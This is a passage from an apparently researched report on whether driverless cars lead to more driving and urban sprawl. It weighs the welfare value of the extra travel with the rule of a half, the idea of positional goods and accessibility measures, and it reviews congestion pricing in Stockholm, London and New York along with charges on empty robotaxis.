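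The finding that small improvements would be enough is encouraging, but it is about how passengers would respond and doesn't cover how hard the improvements are to make. To cut journey time by 10 percent, a train's average speed, including stops, has to rise by 11 percent. More frequent trains may be easier to provide. Shiller suggests automating them, so that the cars of one long train could run separately every few minutes without each needing a driver.

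### The case against sprawl

Riggs and Boswell (2016), in *Why Autonomous Vehicles Probably Won't Induce Sprawl*, argued that fears of sprawl were exaggerated. Land-use plans, greenbelts and limits on water supply already restrict building at the edge of many cities, and driverless cars would not remove these limits. Many Americans want to live in walkable places, and they choose homes for their schools, prices and neighbours as well as for the commute. People also value time at home with family and friends. Riggs and Boswell also expected better information about the costs of each trip to help travellers choose more wisely.

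Their first argument has held up best, but it applies only to places with strict controls. Larson and Zhao chose cities with light regulation and plenty of flat, open land, where sprawl is easiest, so the two accounts can both be right about different cities. Even a strict greenbelt may not stop long commutes, because people can live in a town on the far side of it. Riggs and Boswell conceded that growth controls might need to change to discourage this.

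Housing preferences are weaker protection. Someone who chooses a home for its schools or price may accept a long commute, and a driverless car makes that easier. The city can also grow outward without everyone wanting a suburban home. *Anticipating land-use impacts of self-driving vehicles in the Austin, Texas, region*, which simulated individual households, predicted 5.3 percent fewer households in the city and 5.6 percent more outside it if all cars were driverless. That shift is noticeable, but much smaller than the "unprecedented wave of sprawl" that Riggs and Boswell were arguing against.

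The best evidence for their view of how people value time comes from a survey in *Autonomous Driving and Residential Location Preferences* (2019), in which respondents chose among combinations of home and commute. They would pay about 25 Australian dollars to avoid an hour's commute in an ordinary car, and between 24 and 28 to avoid one in a driverless car. The difference is well within the margin of error. If time in a driverless car is as burdensome as driving, the main reason for the city to spread disappears.

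But the respondents were imagining a car they had never used. Households in Sacramento that had a chauffeur for a week or two took longer trips, which suggests that not having to drive does matter. The period was far too short to show whether anyone would move house.

The argument about information has held up least well over time. Knowing the cost of each trip might persuade someone to walk three blocks instead of driving, but it gives no reason to avoid a long commute that has become cheap and comfortable. Riggs and Boswell also could not have foreseen how many people would stop commuting every day.

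### Remote work

Widespread remote work encourages people to live farther out, but it also reduces how much driverless cars would add to that effect. In the one-centre example, each mile of distance costs $400 a year for someone who drives to work five days a week, but only $160 for someone who goes in twice. A driverless car lowers the cost by $150 a mile for the five-day commuter and by $60 for the two-day commuter.

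The same arithmetic suggests that people who go to the office twice a week and can work or sleep in the car might move farthest. Each mile of distance would cost them $100 a year, a quarter of what a daily driver pays now. The models above cannot capture this combination because they assume a commute on every working day or, in Zakharenko's case, none at all.

### Owned cars and fleets

The effect on cities also depends on whether people own driverless cars or hire them, because a robotaxi passenger pays the full cost of every trip and an owner does not.

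The 45 percent expansion that Larson and Zhao predict with a shared fleet depends on a fare of only 30 cents a mile plus 3 cents a minute. They compare this with Uber's 2017 rates in Washington, DC, of $1.08 a mile and 17 cents a minute. At 30 miles an hour, and with passengers' time still valued at 20 cents a mile, each mile of distance in the example would cost about $280 a year at their fare and about $810 at Uber's rates. The higher figure is twice the cost of driving an ordinary car, so someone who gave up a car for robotaxis at that price would have good reason to move closer to work.

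The low fare assumes that a $30,000 car stays busy for sixteen hours a day, but commuters mostly want to travel at the same time. Shiller guesses that a Waymo costs around $150,000 and doubts that a company would buy enough of them to serve the rush hour if many would sit idle the rest of the day. He expects private ownership to win in the suburbs, where robotaxis take longer to arrive and parents want to leave child seats in the car.

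Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous vehicles, urban deployment, and welfare effects*, model private and shared driverless cars together. They assume that shared cars need no parking in the city but are less comfortable than private ones. In their model, the city can grow or shrink, depending on the cost of travel and the share of people who use the shared fleet. They also find that leaving out congestion, as Zakharenko did, overstates how large the city becomes. Goff reports in *Transportation Technology* that a survey-based model by Batur and colleagues predicts more extra travel with private ownership than with cars on demand.

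### How long it would take

Larson and Zhao's model in effect rebuilds the whole city after each change, ignoring zoning rules and old buildings. But in a region that adds 1 percent to its housing every year, homes built over a decade make up only about a tenth of the total. Rents could respond sooner, because buyers can bid for existing houses in distant suburbs as soon as the commute improves. Interstate highways took decades to have their full effect on American central cities.

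The two forces in the models may also work at different speeds. A household can buy a driverless car and move farther out straight away. A developer can replace a downtown car park only when enough drivers have stopped using it, and many cities would first have to drop their rules on how much parking a new building must have. A city could therefore spread for years before its centre filled in, and the houses built on farmland in the meantime would remain.

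## If people travel more, has the benefit been lost?

A commuter with a driverless car who moves to a bigger house and reads on the longer drive to work presumably prefers this to her old life. If so, the extra miles are part of what she gained from the car. Planners who count miles and minutes, however, tend to record longer commutes and fuller roads as losses.

Yglesias (2023), in *What does "induced demand" really amount to?*, makes this objection with the example of a metro extension in Los Angeles. Suppose the new line fills with passengers, some making trips they would not have made before and others leaving their cars at home. The emptier roads then attract other drivers until traffic is as bad as it was. If that outcome makes a widened highway a failure, it makes the metro a failure too, but Yglesias thinks the metro would obviously be a success, because more people would get to more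 places.

The economist Scott Sumner made a similar case in a 2024 post for Econlib. When managers consider enlarging a cinema that keeps selling out, the people who expect bigger audiences normally favour the expansion. Sumner found it odd that in the dispute over a bigger bridge between Portland, Oregon, and Vancouver, Washington, opponents predicted more traffic while supporters assumed there would be no increase. Like Anas, he rejected the claim that new traffic would bring back all the old congestion. A reader added that a bigger cinema might mostly let people go to the showing they wanted instead of an inconvenient one, which is a benefit even if the total audience hardly grows.

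People make the extra trips for ordinary reasons. In *Induced Travel Demand Induces Media Attention*, Polzin (2023) mentions reaching a better job, shopping where prices are lower and getting home in time to eat with the family. The transport researcher Robert Cervero pointed out in *Induced travel studies inducing bad investments*, published in ACCESS Magazine, that a new lane attracts traffic only if it offers a benefit such as higher speed. A lane added to a quiet rural road attracts hardly any traffic.

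The comparison with the metro holds for the people making the new trips, but it leaves out their effect on other travellers. A metro usually runs more often when more people use it, whereas extra drivers slow each other down.

### Adding up the gains and costs

Economists have a standard way to value new trips, the "rule of a half", which the UK Department for Transport's *TAG Unit A1.3 User and Provider Impacts* (2025) explains. It starts from the traveller's surplus, which is what a trip is worth to her minus what she gives up to make it. If she would accept a journey of up to 20 minutes and it takes 15, her surplus is 5 minutes. A new road that cuts the journey to 12 minutes raises her surplus to 8.

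Suppose that an improvement lowers the generalised cost of a trip from $10 to $8 and that the number of trips rises from 100 to 120. The 100 existing trips each cost $2 less, a gain of $200. Each of the 20 new trips must be worth less than $10 to the person making it, or she would have made it before, and at least $8, or she would not make it now. Her gain is therefore somewhere between nothing and $2. If the new trips are spread evenly over that range, the average gain is $1, half the fall in cost, and the total is $20. Travellers gain $220 altogether. With $P$ for the cost of a trip and $T$ for the number of trips, before (0) and after (1),

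$$\text{travellers' gain} = \tfrac{1}{2}(T_0 + T_1)(P_0 - P_1).$$

The next step is to subtract the external cost of the 20 new trips.

| External cost of each new trip | Total cost to others | Net gain to society |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $220 |
| $5 | $100 | $120 |
| $11 | $220 | $0 |
| $15 | $300 | -$80 |

This table leaves out the delay that these travellers cause each other, because the $8 already includes it. Without the new travellers, the trip might have cost only $7. The external cost here is harm to everyone else, such as pollution, noise, danger to pedestrians and delay on other roads.

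If each new trip has an external cost of $5, the improvement is well worth having but the new trips are not, because together they bring the people who make them $20 and cost others $100. As a group, they are worthwhile only if each costs others less than $1. Sumner can therefore be right that the bridge is a good project even though it gets busier, and its opponents can be right that the additional traffic does more harm than good.

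The break-even external cost depends on how strongly people respond. Dividing the travellers' gain by the number of new trips gives

$$(P_0 - P_1)\left(\frac{T_0}{T_1 - T_0} + \frac{1}{2}\right),$$

which is $11 with 20 new trips but only $3 with 100. A strong response makes an improvement look popular, and it also means that a much smaller harm per trip is enough to cancel the gain.

If new traffic pushes the cost of a trip back to $10, travellers gain nothing, however many trips they make. That makes it hard to accept the fundamental law of highway congestion and still value the extra driving. In *Let's be Honest About Highway Expansions*, published by the UC Davis Institute of Transportation Studies, Susan Handy expects congestion to be about as bad five years after a widening, but says the real benefit is that people can drive more. Both can be true only if drivers gain something that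 travel times don't measure. For example, they might leave home an hour later and still arrive on time.

A passenger's generalised cost in a driverless car can stay below its old level even in slower traffic. Taiebat and colleagues put the time cost of a mile at about 58 cents. If automation cut this by 30 percent, and the roads had enough spare room for speeds to stay the same, their elasticity of 0.4 implies that people would travel about 15 miles more for every 100 they used to drive. By the rule of a half, they would gain about $18.70 per 100 original miles. Each extra mile would have to cost others over $1.20 to cancel this. If empty trips raised the increase to 39 miles, as they would at the rate in the Sacramento experiment, 48 cents a mile would be enough. Pollution, noise and danger seem unlikely to cost that much on a quiet road, so the gain there probably survives. In a crowded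 city the empty cars would also delay other people, which makes a loss much more likely.

The rule of a half is an approximation, and the Department for Transport warns that it can overstate the benefit when costs change a lot. If the cost of a trip halves from $10 to $5 and trips double from 100 to 200, the rule gives a gain of $750. If demand has a constant elasticity of one, the exact gain is $693.

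A larger error is to leave out the new trips, which a World Bank note on appraisal describes as the historical practice. In the example, a planner who assumes that traffic will stay at 100 trips forecasts a cost of $7 and a gain of $300. Because he leaves out the delay that new travellers cause as well as the $20 they gain, he overstates the total gain by $80. Researchers in Norway and Denmark found that this kind of omission biases road appraisals in favour of building, according to Streetsblog USA's *Traffic studies systematically overstate the benefits of road projects* (2012).

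### How large are the costs to others?

Handy, who also counts vibration and the land that roads and buildings take up, concludes that external costs offset the benefits of a wider road "in part or in whole". Only particular cases can show whether they offset all of the benefits or just some.

In a 2005 study of California quoted by Streetsblog USA, the net benefit of a suburban highway expansion fell by half if the project led 60,000 people, about 2 percent of the region's population, to move from the city to the suburbs and add to the traffic. That is a large loss from a small migration, but the expansion still had a net benefit.

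Milena Almagro and colleagues modelled the reverse case, in which people travel less because Chicago charges for its roads. Society would gain a great deal because external costs would fall, but travellers would be worse off even if the city returned all the revenue to them. This supports part of the case for induced trips, since people who gave up trips would lose something they valued. It also suggests that many trips in Chicago today harm other people more than they benefit the traveller.

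Some of those other people never use the improved technology. If driverless cars slow the road, bus passengers lose because their trips take longer and are no more pleasant than before, and people who live beside the road and stay at home lose too. Neither group is counted in the example's 120 trips, so the appraiser has to look for them.

### Sensible choices with a bad joint result

Suppose parents in a town are happy for their children to walk to school while the streets are quiet. A few start driving, which makes walking a little more dangerous, so some of their neighbours drive too. Eventually nearly everyone does. Each family is right to drive now that the streets are busy, but most would be better off if all the children walked. A parent's choice to drive shows only that driving is the best option left to her.

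In principle, the welfare calculation can handle this case. Each car on the school run endangers children who walk, and an appraiser can include that danger as an external cost. But the danger is easy to miss, because few children get hurt once they have stopped walking.

The economist Fred Hirsch thought problems of this kind became more common as societies grew richer. In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), he distinguished the material economy, where higher productivity can keep increasing supply, from the positional economy, which covers things that are scarce by nature or social convention, or "subject to congestion or crowding through more extensive use" (quoted in the University of Ferrara's *Note Biografiche*). In *Why do we still worship at the altar of economic growth?*, his son Donald Hirsch gives the examples of a top job and an empty beach, which do not become more plentiful when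 more people compete for them.

Emerich (1977), in *Progress on Tiptoe*, compares this to a man at a crowded circus who stands on tiptoe to see better. Soon everyone is on tiptoe, and they see no better than before but have sore calves. A review by Shugarman (1978), in *The Social Limits of Bourgeois Democracy*, gives an example about travel. A family saves up for a car to visit a park outside the city, sits in stop-and-go traffic for eight hours, and finds the park crowded and polluted.

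The French philosopher André Gorz had already applied the idea to cars in *Social ideology of the motorcar*. He argued that a car is useful only as long as most people don't have one, whereas a vacuum cleaner works just as well when everyone does. He compared cars to seaside villas. If 14 million families each had 10 metres of beach, they would need 140,000 kilometres of coast.

Gorz's argument goes too far. A car keeps its owner dry even in a jam, and in nearly all the cities that Campanelli and colleagues measured, it still gave better access than public transport. But he is right about the benefits that depend on other people staying away, such as a clear road at eight in the morning or a free space outside the shop. A driverless car also has both kinds of benefit. Being able to sleep on the way home is a material gain, which the neighbours' cars do not take away. A quiet house at the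 edge of the city is a positional gain, because the house is no longer at the edge once others build beyond it.

Critics have objected to Hirsch's broader claim. Gershuny (1978), in *Standing on each other's shoulders?*, tried to refute the view that economic growth only raises the price of positional goods, though Hirsch's own distinction suggests he claimed less than that. Lee (2016), in *Fred Hirsch's Social Limits to Growth*, argues that Hirsch treated too many goods as positional and that people can nearly always opt out of competing for them, as when someone who can't afford Manhattan lives happily in Minneapolis.

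Lee's reply works well for status but badly for crowding. Nobody needs a house in a fashionable district, whereas most people need to get to work. A commuter who doesn't care what her neighbours drive is still delayed by their cars, and opting out is hardest where other ways to travel have disappeared.

### Distance and access

The Department for Transport concedes that treating every trip as a free choice can exaggerate how much choice people have, because in the short term they are tied to their existing homes and jobs. Lock-in extends this problem over decades. For example, suppose a woman used to walk five minutes to a grocer, but her neighbours began driving to a supermarket, the grocer closed, and now she drives 15 minutes to the supermarket too. If a wider road cuts the drive to 12 minutes, an appraiser records a three-minute gain. That is correct for the road on its own, but her trip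 is still seven minutes longer than her old walk.

Mobility is how far and how easily people can move. Accessibility is how many useful destinations a person can reach in a given time and at a given cost. Most people want the second, and the first is only one way to get it. Nellthorp, Batley and colleagues (2025), in *Welfare Appraisal under Land Use Change*, describe a common measure that adds up the destinations and gives less weight to those that cost more to reach:

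$$A = \sum_j R_j\, e^{-\alpha g_j},$$

where $R_j$ is the number of opportunities at place $j$, $g_j$ is the generalised cost of getting there, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the weight falls. The table uses minutes for cost and 0.1 for $\alpha$. All the shops are in the town centre at first, and later all of them are at a retail park.

| Where the shops are | Distance | By car | Access by car | By bus | Access by bus |
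|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 in the town centre | 2 miles | 10 minutes | 7.4 | 20 minutes | 2.7 |
| 20 at the retail park | 10 miles | 10 minutes | 7.4 | 50 minutes | 0.1 |
| 60 at the retail park | 10 miles | 15 minutes | 13.4 | 50 minutes | 0.4 |

When the same 20 shops move to the retail park, a driver on the new road goes five times as far to reach what she could reach before. Her mobility has risen without any gain in accessibility, and if she pays for fuel by the mile, she is worse off. If the park has 60 shops, the longer drive gives her more choice, but a bus passenger is worse off whether there are 20 shops or 60.

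Cervero gives the example of someone who replaces a two-mile trip to an expensive neighbourhood shop with a ten-mile drive to Walmart. If the neighbourhood shop is still open, she must prefer the longer trip, and she accepts the extra eight miles to get something she wants. If it has closed, an observer cannot tell from the extra distance whether she is better off.

The standard rule of a half misses this because it measures changes in the cost of travel and assumes that the destinations stay the same. Nellthorp and colleagues propose adding the change in what each destination is worth. Suppose that a road makes a trip to the town centre $2 cheaper but also draws away half the shops, so that each visit is worth $3 less. The standard rule counts a gain of $2 a trip, but with the addition the result is a loss of $1. The proposal was still theoretical when they published it, and there were no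 agreed values for what makes a place worth visiting. They expect it to favour new railway lines and plans that combine transport with housing, so it would not always count against transport projects.

### Who gains

A single total can also hide a transfer from one group to another. If 1,000 commuters each gain $2 from driverless cars and 300 bus passengers each lose $5, the net gain is $500. But a dollar usually matters more to someone with a low income. If a dollar lost by a bus passenger counts for more than about $1.33 gained by a commuter, the change is a loss overall. Economists cannot determine the right weight by measurement, but they can report the effects on each group separately. The Department for Transport advises analysts to plan for this from the start, because models usually give only the net number of people who switch between car, bus and train, not the effect on each person.

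People who cannot drive have the most to gain. In the Sacramento experiment, retired people's households more than doubled their driving. *Real-World Simulations of Life with an Autonomous Vehicle Suggest Increased Mobility* (Harb, Walker and Malik, 2021) reports that elderly and disabled participants described substantial improvements in their lives. They felt freer to travel at night and over long distances, and those who had depended on public transport no longer had to plan around its timetable.

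The rule of a half is a poor guide to what such trips are worth. It assumes that a new traveller was already close to making the trip, and the Department for Transport notes that it breaks down when a way of travelling did not exist before. Suppose a blind woman would pay up to $25 to visit her sister across town but stays at home because a taxi costs $30. If a driverless car takes her for $8, she gains $17, while the average new traveller in the earlier example gained $1. Her trip would be worth making even at an external cost of $15, which was enough to turn the whole improvement in that example into a loss.

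This is a strong reason not to treat every extra mile as waste, but it does not justify the empty trips, which made up nearly half of the increase in Sacramento. Harb and colleagues suggest that governments could discourage empty trips while making allowances for elderly, disabled and low-income people. The benefit to people who cannot drive depends on whether they can afford a ride and whether a wheelchair fits in the car.

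### A rule for judging extra travel

More travel is welcome if the people travelling more would still choose to do so after paying for the harm it does to others, and would choose it even if their old alternatives were still available. Sumner's test for the bridge is close to the first condition. He would want a toll equal to the external costs, including congestion, pollution and sprawl, before judging whether the bridge was worth building. The second condition is needed because people may pay the toll for trips they have to make because the local shop has closed, as well as for trips they want to make.

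The rule needs adjusting for income, because what people would pay depends on how much money they have. A cleaner on a night shift might give up a trip that matters a great deal to her at a price a rich man would pay for a trivial one. For people with little money, a better question is whether they would make the trip at that price if they had an average income.

The blind woman's visit to her sister passes the test easily, as does a weekend drive to the coast on an empty road. A longer commute from a bigger house might pass at ten in the morning but fail at eight, when the commuter delays thousands of others. The ten-mile drive to the supermarket passes if the grocer is still open and the driver chooses to go past it. A car that circles the block for an hour to save its owner a parking fee would pass only if the fee were higher than the cost of the energy, the wear and the delay to everyone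 behind it, which is rarely the case on a busy street.

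## Which policies keep a gain from being used up?

If the owner of a driverless car had to pay for the delay it causes, she would probably let it park instead of having it circle the block to avoid a parking fee. Economists have recommended charges of this kind for a century, and a few large cities now have them. Those cities' experience is the best guide to what charges on driverless cars could achieve.

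### Why a price can do what extra lanes cannot

In 1920 the British economist Arthur Pigou described two roads between the same two places, one wide but slow, the other narrow but fast. Suppose that 5,000 drivers make the trip each morning. The wide road always takes 30 minutes. The narrow one takes 10 minutes plus one minute for every 100 cars on it. Drivers keep choosing the narrow road until it is no faster than the wide one, which happens when 2,000 of them use it. Everyone then takes 30 minutes, so the narrow road saves no one any time.

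Doubling the narrow road's capacity, so that it takes 200 cars to add a minute, saves no time. The road attracts 4,000 drivers, and the trip still takes 30 minutes.

A toll does better. If $n$ cars use the original narrow road, one more car delays each of them by a hundredth of a minute, or $n/100$ minutes altogether. Including its own trip, the last car adds $10 + 2n/100$ minutes to total travel time. When $n$ is 1,000, this equals the 30 minutes the trip would take on the wide road. The best toll equals the delay the last car causes other drivers at that point, which is 10 minutes, or $3 if drivers value their time at $18 an hour.

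| | Cars on the narrow road | Time on the narrow road | Total time, all drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No toll | 2,000 | 30 minutes | 150,000 minutes |
| Double the capacity, no toll | 4,000 | 30 minutes | 150,000 minutes |
| $3 toll | 1,000 | 20 minutes | 140,000 minutes |

The toll saves 10,000 minutes, worth $3,000, and the city collects $3,000. The drivers are no better off, because each pays $3 to travel for 20 minutes instead of 30, a saving worth $3 to them. They gain only if the city returns the money or spends it on something they want. The toll is still an improvement because, as *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025) points out, a government can share out toll revenue, but nobody can recover time spent in a queue.

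In the American economist William Vickrey's 1969 model, all drivers have to pass through the same bottleneck, and they weigh the wait against arriving too early or too late. According to Hawkins Tech Lab's *William Vickrey and Transportation Economics*, a toll that rises and falls over the rush hour can eliminate the queue without changing when each driver passes the bottleneck.

A driver's own wait is a poor guide to the toll she should pay. Vickrey's *Principles of Efficient Congestion Pricing* (1992) gives the example of a road that is full from 7 to 10 in the morning. A car that gets through at 7:10 may have waited only five minutes, but it makes the queue one car longer until 10, which delays other people by a total of 2.83 hours. A car that gets through at 9:55 may have waited 15 minutes, but it delays other people by a total of only five minutes.

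Driverless cars make queues a worse way to ration a road. If a trip is worth $6 to someone who would pay 30 cents to avoid a minute in traffic, a 20-minute queue will put her off. If she can sleep on the way and would pay only 15 cents, the queue has to last 40 minutes. A queue hardly discourages an owner from sending an empty car. A $6 toll discourages the trip equally in all three cases.

The effect of congestion pricing, which charges drivers for using busy roads at busy times, should last longer than that of a new lane. Widening a road makes driving faster, which attracts more traffic. A toll road also draws some drivers back once they notice that it is faster, but they still have to pay. This may be part of the reason new motorways attracted much less traffic in European cities that tolled them.

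### Stockholm

Stockholm tried congestion pricing before its residents voted on it. From January to July 2006, drivers paid 10 to 20 kronor (about $1.30 to $2.70 at the time) each time they entered or left the inner city, up to 60 kronor a day. The price was highest at rush hour, and evenings and weekends were free.

Traffic across the ring fell by about a fifth, and queueing times on the main approaches fell by a third to a half. The city had added buses four months earlier without visibly affecting car traffic, so the charge was almost certainly the cause. Most of the traffic came back when the trial ended, and it fell again when the charge became permanent in August 2007. Five years after the trial, traffic was still about a fifth below its old level, even though the region had grown.

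Only about a third of Stockholm residents supported the congestion charge before the trial. In the referendum of September 2006, 53 percent of valid votes in the city favoured it, and support later rose to around 70 percent. Seeing the queues shrink probably changed some minds. The national government also put the revenue towards new roads, which made the charge more acceptable to drivers. But most voters in the surrounding municipalities that held their own referendums opposed it, and they had more reason to drive across the charging ring.

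### London

In February 2003, London began charging drivers a flat £5 a day to use its central eight square miles on weekdays. In the first year, 18 percent fewer vehicles with four or more wheels entered the zone. Transport for London, which runs the scheme, measured delay as the extra time it took to drive a kilometre compared with empty streets. This delay fell from 2.3 minutes to 1.6, but was back to 2.3 by 2007.

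Transport for London blamed the slowdown on a loss of road capacity. Utility companies were digging up streets to replace gas and water mains, and the city had given road space and green time at traffic lights to buses, cyclists and pedestrians. Induced demand was not the cause, because about a fifth fewer vehicles were still entering the charging zone than before the charge. Part of the drivers' gain therefore went to bus passengers, cyclists and pedestrians rather than disappearing. Without the charge, the same changes would probably have made traffic much slower than in 2002.

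The scheme also exempted minicabs until 2019, a gap that matters for robotaxis. The number of minicabs licensed in London grew by about three-quarters between 2013 and 2017, as Uber expanded. Even without an exemption, the charge is a flat daily fee, raised to £18 in January 2026, so an operator pays the same for a car that makes one trip as for one that drives around the zone all day.

### New York

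On 5 January 2025, New York began charging cars $9 a day to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street, with a 75 percent discount at night. The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs the city's subway and buses, collects the toll and uses the revenue to improve public transport.

Published figures on the effects of New York's congestion toll vary widely because they measure different things. The MTA's *Congestion Relief Zone Tolling First Evaluation Report* (2026) mostly compares 2025 with 2024. *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing* (Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2026) uses Google Maps data to compare New York with a weighted combination of other large American cities, which serves as an estimate of what would have happened without the toll. Slides published by the US Transportation Research Board (TRB) give the speed of trips that stayed inside the zone.

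| Measure | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles entering, compared with a baseline from 2022 and 2023 | -11% | MTA |
| Vehicle miles travelled in the zone | -7.1% | MTA |
| Speed in the zone during peak toll hours | +4.6% | MTA |
| Speed of trips entirely inside the zone | +1% | TRB |
| Speed in the zone, compared with no toll | +11% | Cook and colleagues |
| Morning speed on bridges and tunnels into the zone | +23% | MTA |

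If speeds in Manhattan rose by 4.6 percent in a year and ended up 11 percent higher than they would have been without the toll, then without it they would have fallen by about 6 percent. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from different data and cover different hours. The mileage estimate is also uncertain, because it averages two commercial models that showed falls of about 4 and 10 percent.

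Cook and colleagues found that speeds in the zone were 15 percent higher in the first four months but only 10 percent higher after that. The gain probably shrank because some drivers returned when they learned that the streets were faster. Induced demand therefore seems to have used up about a third of the initial gain, but no more.

Vehicle entries to New York's toll zone kept falling in the second year. According to SparkyData's *Twenty months of the toll* (2026), which uses the MTA's camera counts, weekday entries from March to mid-September 2026 were 3.4 percent lower than a year earlier. Cars, pickups and vans fell by 7 percent, while taxis and ride-hailing cars rose by 2 percent and made up more than a third of entries. But yellow taxis averaged 6.5 miles an hour, the lowest speed in the city's open records. Taxis are only part of the traffic, and their speed also depends on roadworks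 and street design. Still, London's experience shows that streets can slow down again even when a charge keeps vehicles out for years.

Cook and colleagues found that traffic also sped up outside the zone, although many opponents had predicted that the toll would push more traffic onto those roads. On roads where at least 80 percent of drivers were going to or from the zone, speeds rose by 6.4 percent. Trips entirely outside the zone became only 0.4 to 1.9 percent faster, but there are far more of them than trips into it. An earlier version of the study, *The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City* (Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2025), estimated that drivers as a group gained at least $14.3 million a week, before counting any benefit from the revenue. In Pigou's example, drivers only break even, because nobody outside the two roads benefits.

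A small fall in traffic can evidently speed up a crowded network considerably. Vickrey estimated that in 1983 one more three-mile trip through midtown Manhattan at 11 in the morning could cause 100 to 300 vehicle-hours of delay over the rest of the day. Many trips at once cannot each cause that much delay. 6sqft's *One year of congestion pricing in NYC* cites the governor's office as saying that 73,000 fewer vehicles now enter the congestion pricing zone each day. If each had caused 100 hours of delay, removing them would save the remaining vehicles an average of about 13 hours each per day.

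The toll brought in $578 million in 2025, according to the TRB slides, and the MTA kept $468 million after costs through October. The toll's effect on air quality is much less clear. The MTA's *ICYMI* (2026), a press release for the toll's first anniversary, announced that pollution in the zone had fallen by 22 percent. But the MTA's evaluation found no significant change in fine particles or nitrogen oxides around the region, and Cook and colleagues could not detect an effect on fine particles.

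### Charges on driverless cars

New York already has a ride-hailing charge that could extend to robotaxis. Instead of the daily toll, Uber and Lyft passengers pay $1.50 for each trip that touches the congestion zone, and taxi passengers pay 75 cents. Empty cars aren't charged, so companies have no direct reason to reduce empty miles.

Taxes on fares have the same weakness. Nevada taxes the fares of driverless services at 3 percent. In 2019, San Francisco's voters approved a tax that explicitly covers driverless cars, at 3.25 percent for a private ride and 1.5 percent for a shared one. On a $20 fare, sharing saves 35 cents in tax, which will persuade hardly anyone to ride with a stranger. Chicago created a stronger incentive in January 2020, when it began charging $3 for a private ride-hailing trip downtown at busy times and $1.25 for a shared one. The pandemic halted shared rides two months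 later, so the policy was never properly tested.

A toll per vehicle would encourage sharing more directly. In Pigou's example, two people who share a car each pay $1.50 and save 10 minutes worth $3, so both are better off even before the city spends the revenue. *Congestion pricing, carpooling, and commuter welfare* makes a similar argument for combining tolls with carpools.

In 2017, Massachusetts legislators proposed a charge of at least 2.5 cents a mile on driverless cars, partly to discourage "zombie cars" that drive around empty. It would have made little difference to someone who lives ten miles from work and pays $20 to park there. If her car costs 30 cents a mile to run, sending it home and back costs $6, and the charge would have raised this to $6.50. Parking would have been the cheaper option only if the charge had exceeded 70 cents a mile.

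By Pigou's reasoning, the charge for driving should be the same whether a car is empty or full, because it delays other people just as much. A separate charge on empty miles makes sense mainly where politicians will not charge all traffic. It would fall on the least valuable trips, and it would be fairly easy to collect from robotaxi companies, which already report their empty mileage in California. Charging households would be harder, because it would require checking whether anyone was in the car.

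Even a high charge per mile would not stop a driverless car from circling the block slowly to avoid paying for parking. At 2 miles an hour, a car covers only 16 miles in eight hours, so a charge of 70 cents a mile would bring the total cost to $16, still less than a $20 parking fee. A charge of $3 an hour instead would bring the total to nearly $29. Millard-Ball, who modelled this behaviour in San Francisco, therefore recommended charging cars for the time they occupy the street, whether parked or moving, as well as for distance.

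### Caps, kerbs and bus lanes

A city can also limit the number of cars. New York stopped issuing most new ride-hailing licences in 2018. In California, the state regulates driverless cars. A 2024 bill would have let large cities there set their own rules, including caps on fleet size, but its sponsor withdrew it.

A cap limits the number of cars but not how far they drive, and the shared cars in the Lisbon simulation drove ten times as far as private ones. New York's taxi regulator tried to deal with this in 2019 by ordering Uber and Lyft to cut the share of time their cars spent without passengers in the busiest part of Manhattan from 41 percent to 31 percent. A state judge struck the rule down as arbitrary. A charge is more flexible than either limit, because a company can still send an empty car to a passenger who will pay enough to cover the charge.

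A city that wants less traffic should sell permits to use the kerb rather than ban waiting there, because a complete ban increased the fleet's driving by nearly 60 percent in the San Francisco simulation. Vickrey suggested raising the price if fewer than 5 percent of spaces are usually free and lowering it if more than 20 percent are. San Francisco has adjusted parking meter prices to demand in roughly this way since a pilot that began in 2011, and it could do the same for robotaxi bays.

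Bus lanes protect bus riders, who gain nothing from being able to sleep in a car, from congestion. If a city lane can carry 700 cars an hour, robotaxis would move about 525 people an hour through it at the 0.75 passengers per vehicle mile that Waymo's California fleet has averaged. Thirty buses an hour with 40 passengers each would move 1,200, and traffic in the other lanes wouldn't slow them down. But bus lanes are hard to keep clear. San Francisco closed part of Market Street to private cars in 2020 to speed up its buses, then let Waymo onto it in 2025.

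### What the models predict

Auld, Zuniga-Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Interactions between Climate Policy and Technology-Influenced Travel Behavior*, simulated Austin, Texas, up to 2040. With highly automated cars that coordinate their cruise control and no policies to reduce carbon emissions, vehicles traveled about 9 percent more miles and used about 13 percent more fuel than without automation. Fuel use per mile must therefore have risen by nearly 4 percent, so the extra driving explains only part of the increase in fuel use.

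Higher energy prices and incentives to buy electric cars more than cancelled the extra fuel use from automation. The size of the effect is uncertain because the published figures are inconsistent. Auld and colleagues report that these policies cut fuel use by 22 percent compared with the automated case and by 27 percent compared with no automation. But if automation raises fuel use from 100 to 113, a 22 percent cut brings it to 88, only 12 percent below the level without automation. Replacing petrol cars with electric ones does little to reduce congestion, and may worsen it if electric cars are cheaper to run.

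A charge per mile targets driving directly. In *A Co-Simulation Platform Coupling Land Use, Transportation, and Building Energy*, Nair, Jiang and colleagues (2026) simulated a fee of 6 cents a mile in the Chicago region. By 2045 it reduced vehicle miles travelled (VMT) by 2.9 percent and drew homes and jobs back towards the centre. In several counties, this relocation accounted for more than one percentage point of the change in travel. In a scenario where 29 percent of people worked from home on a given day, VMT fell by 12.5 percent but the region spread out.

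The result for the fee is close to what the survey estimates of Taiebat and colleagues imply. They put the full price of a mile at about 68 cents, so a 6-cent fee raises it by 9 percent. With an elasticity of 0.39, people would drive about 3 percent less. If automation cut the time cost of a mile by 30 percent, or 17 cents, the fee would offset about a third of the reduction. A 17-cent fee would restore the old price, but charging it everywhere would discourage many harmless trips on quiet roads. A charge that varied with traffic would do more good for the same revenue.

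In *Automated Vehicles are Expected to Increase Driving and Emissions Without Policy Intervention*, Rodier, Jaller and colleagues (2020) also concluded from simulations of the San Francisco Bay Area that road pricing could counteract the harm from automation. The technology may even make pricing easier. In the World Economic Forum's *Will self-driving vehicles increase car use?*, Don MacKenzie of the University of Washington called it a paradox that driverless cars encourage travel but also carry the navigation and communication equipment needed to charge for it.

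### Fairness to low earners

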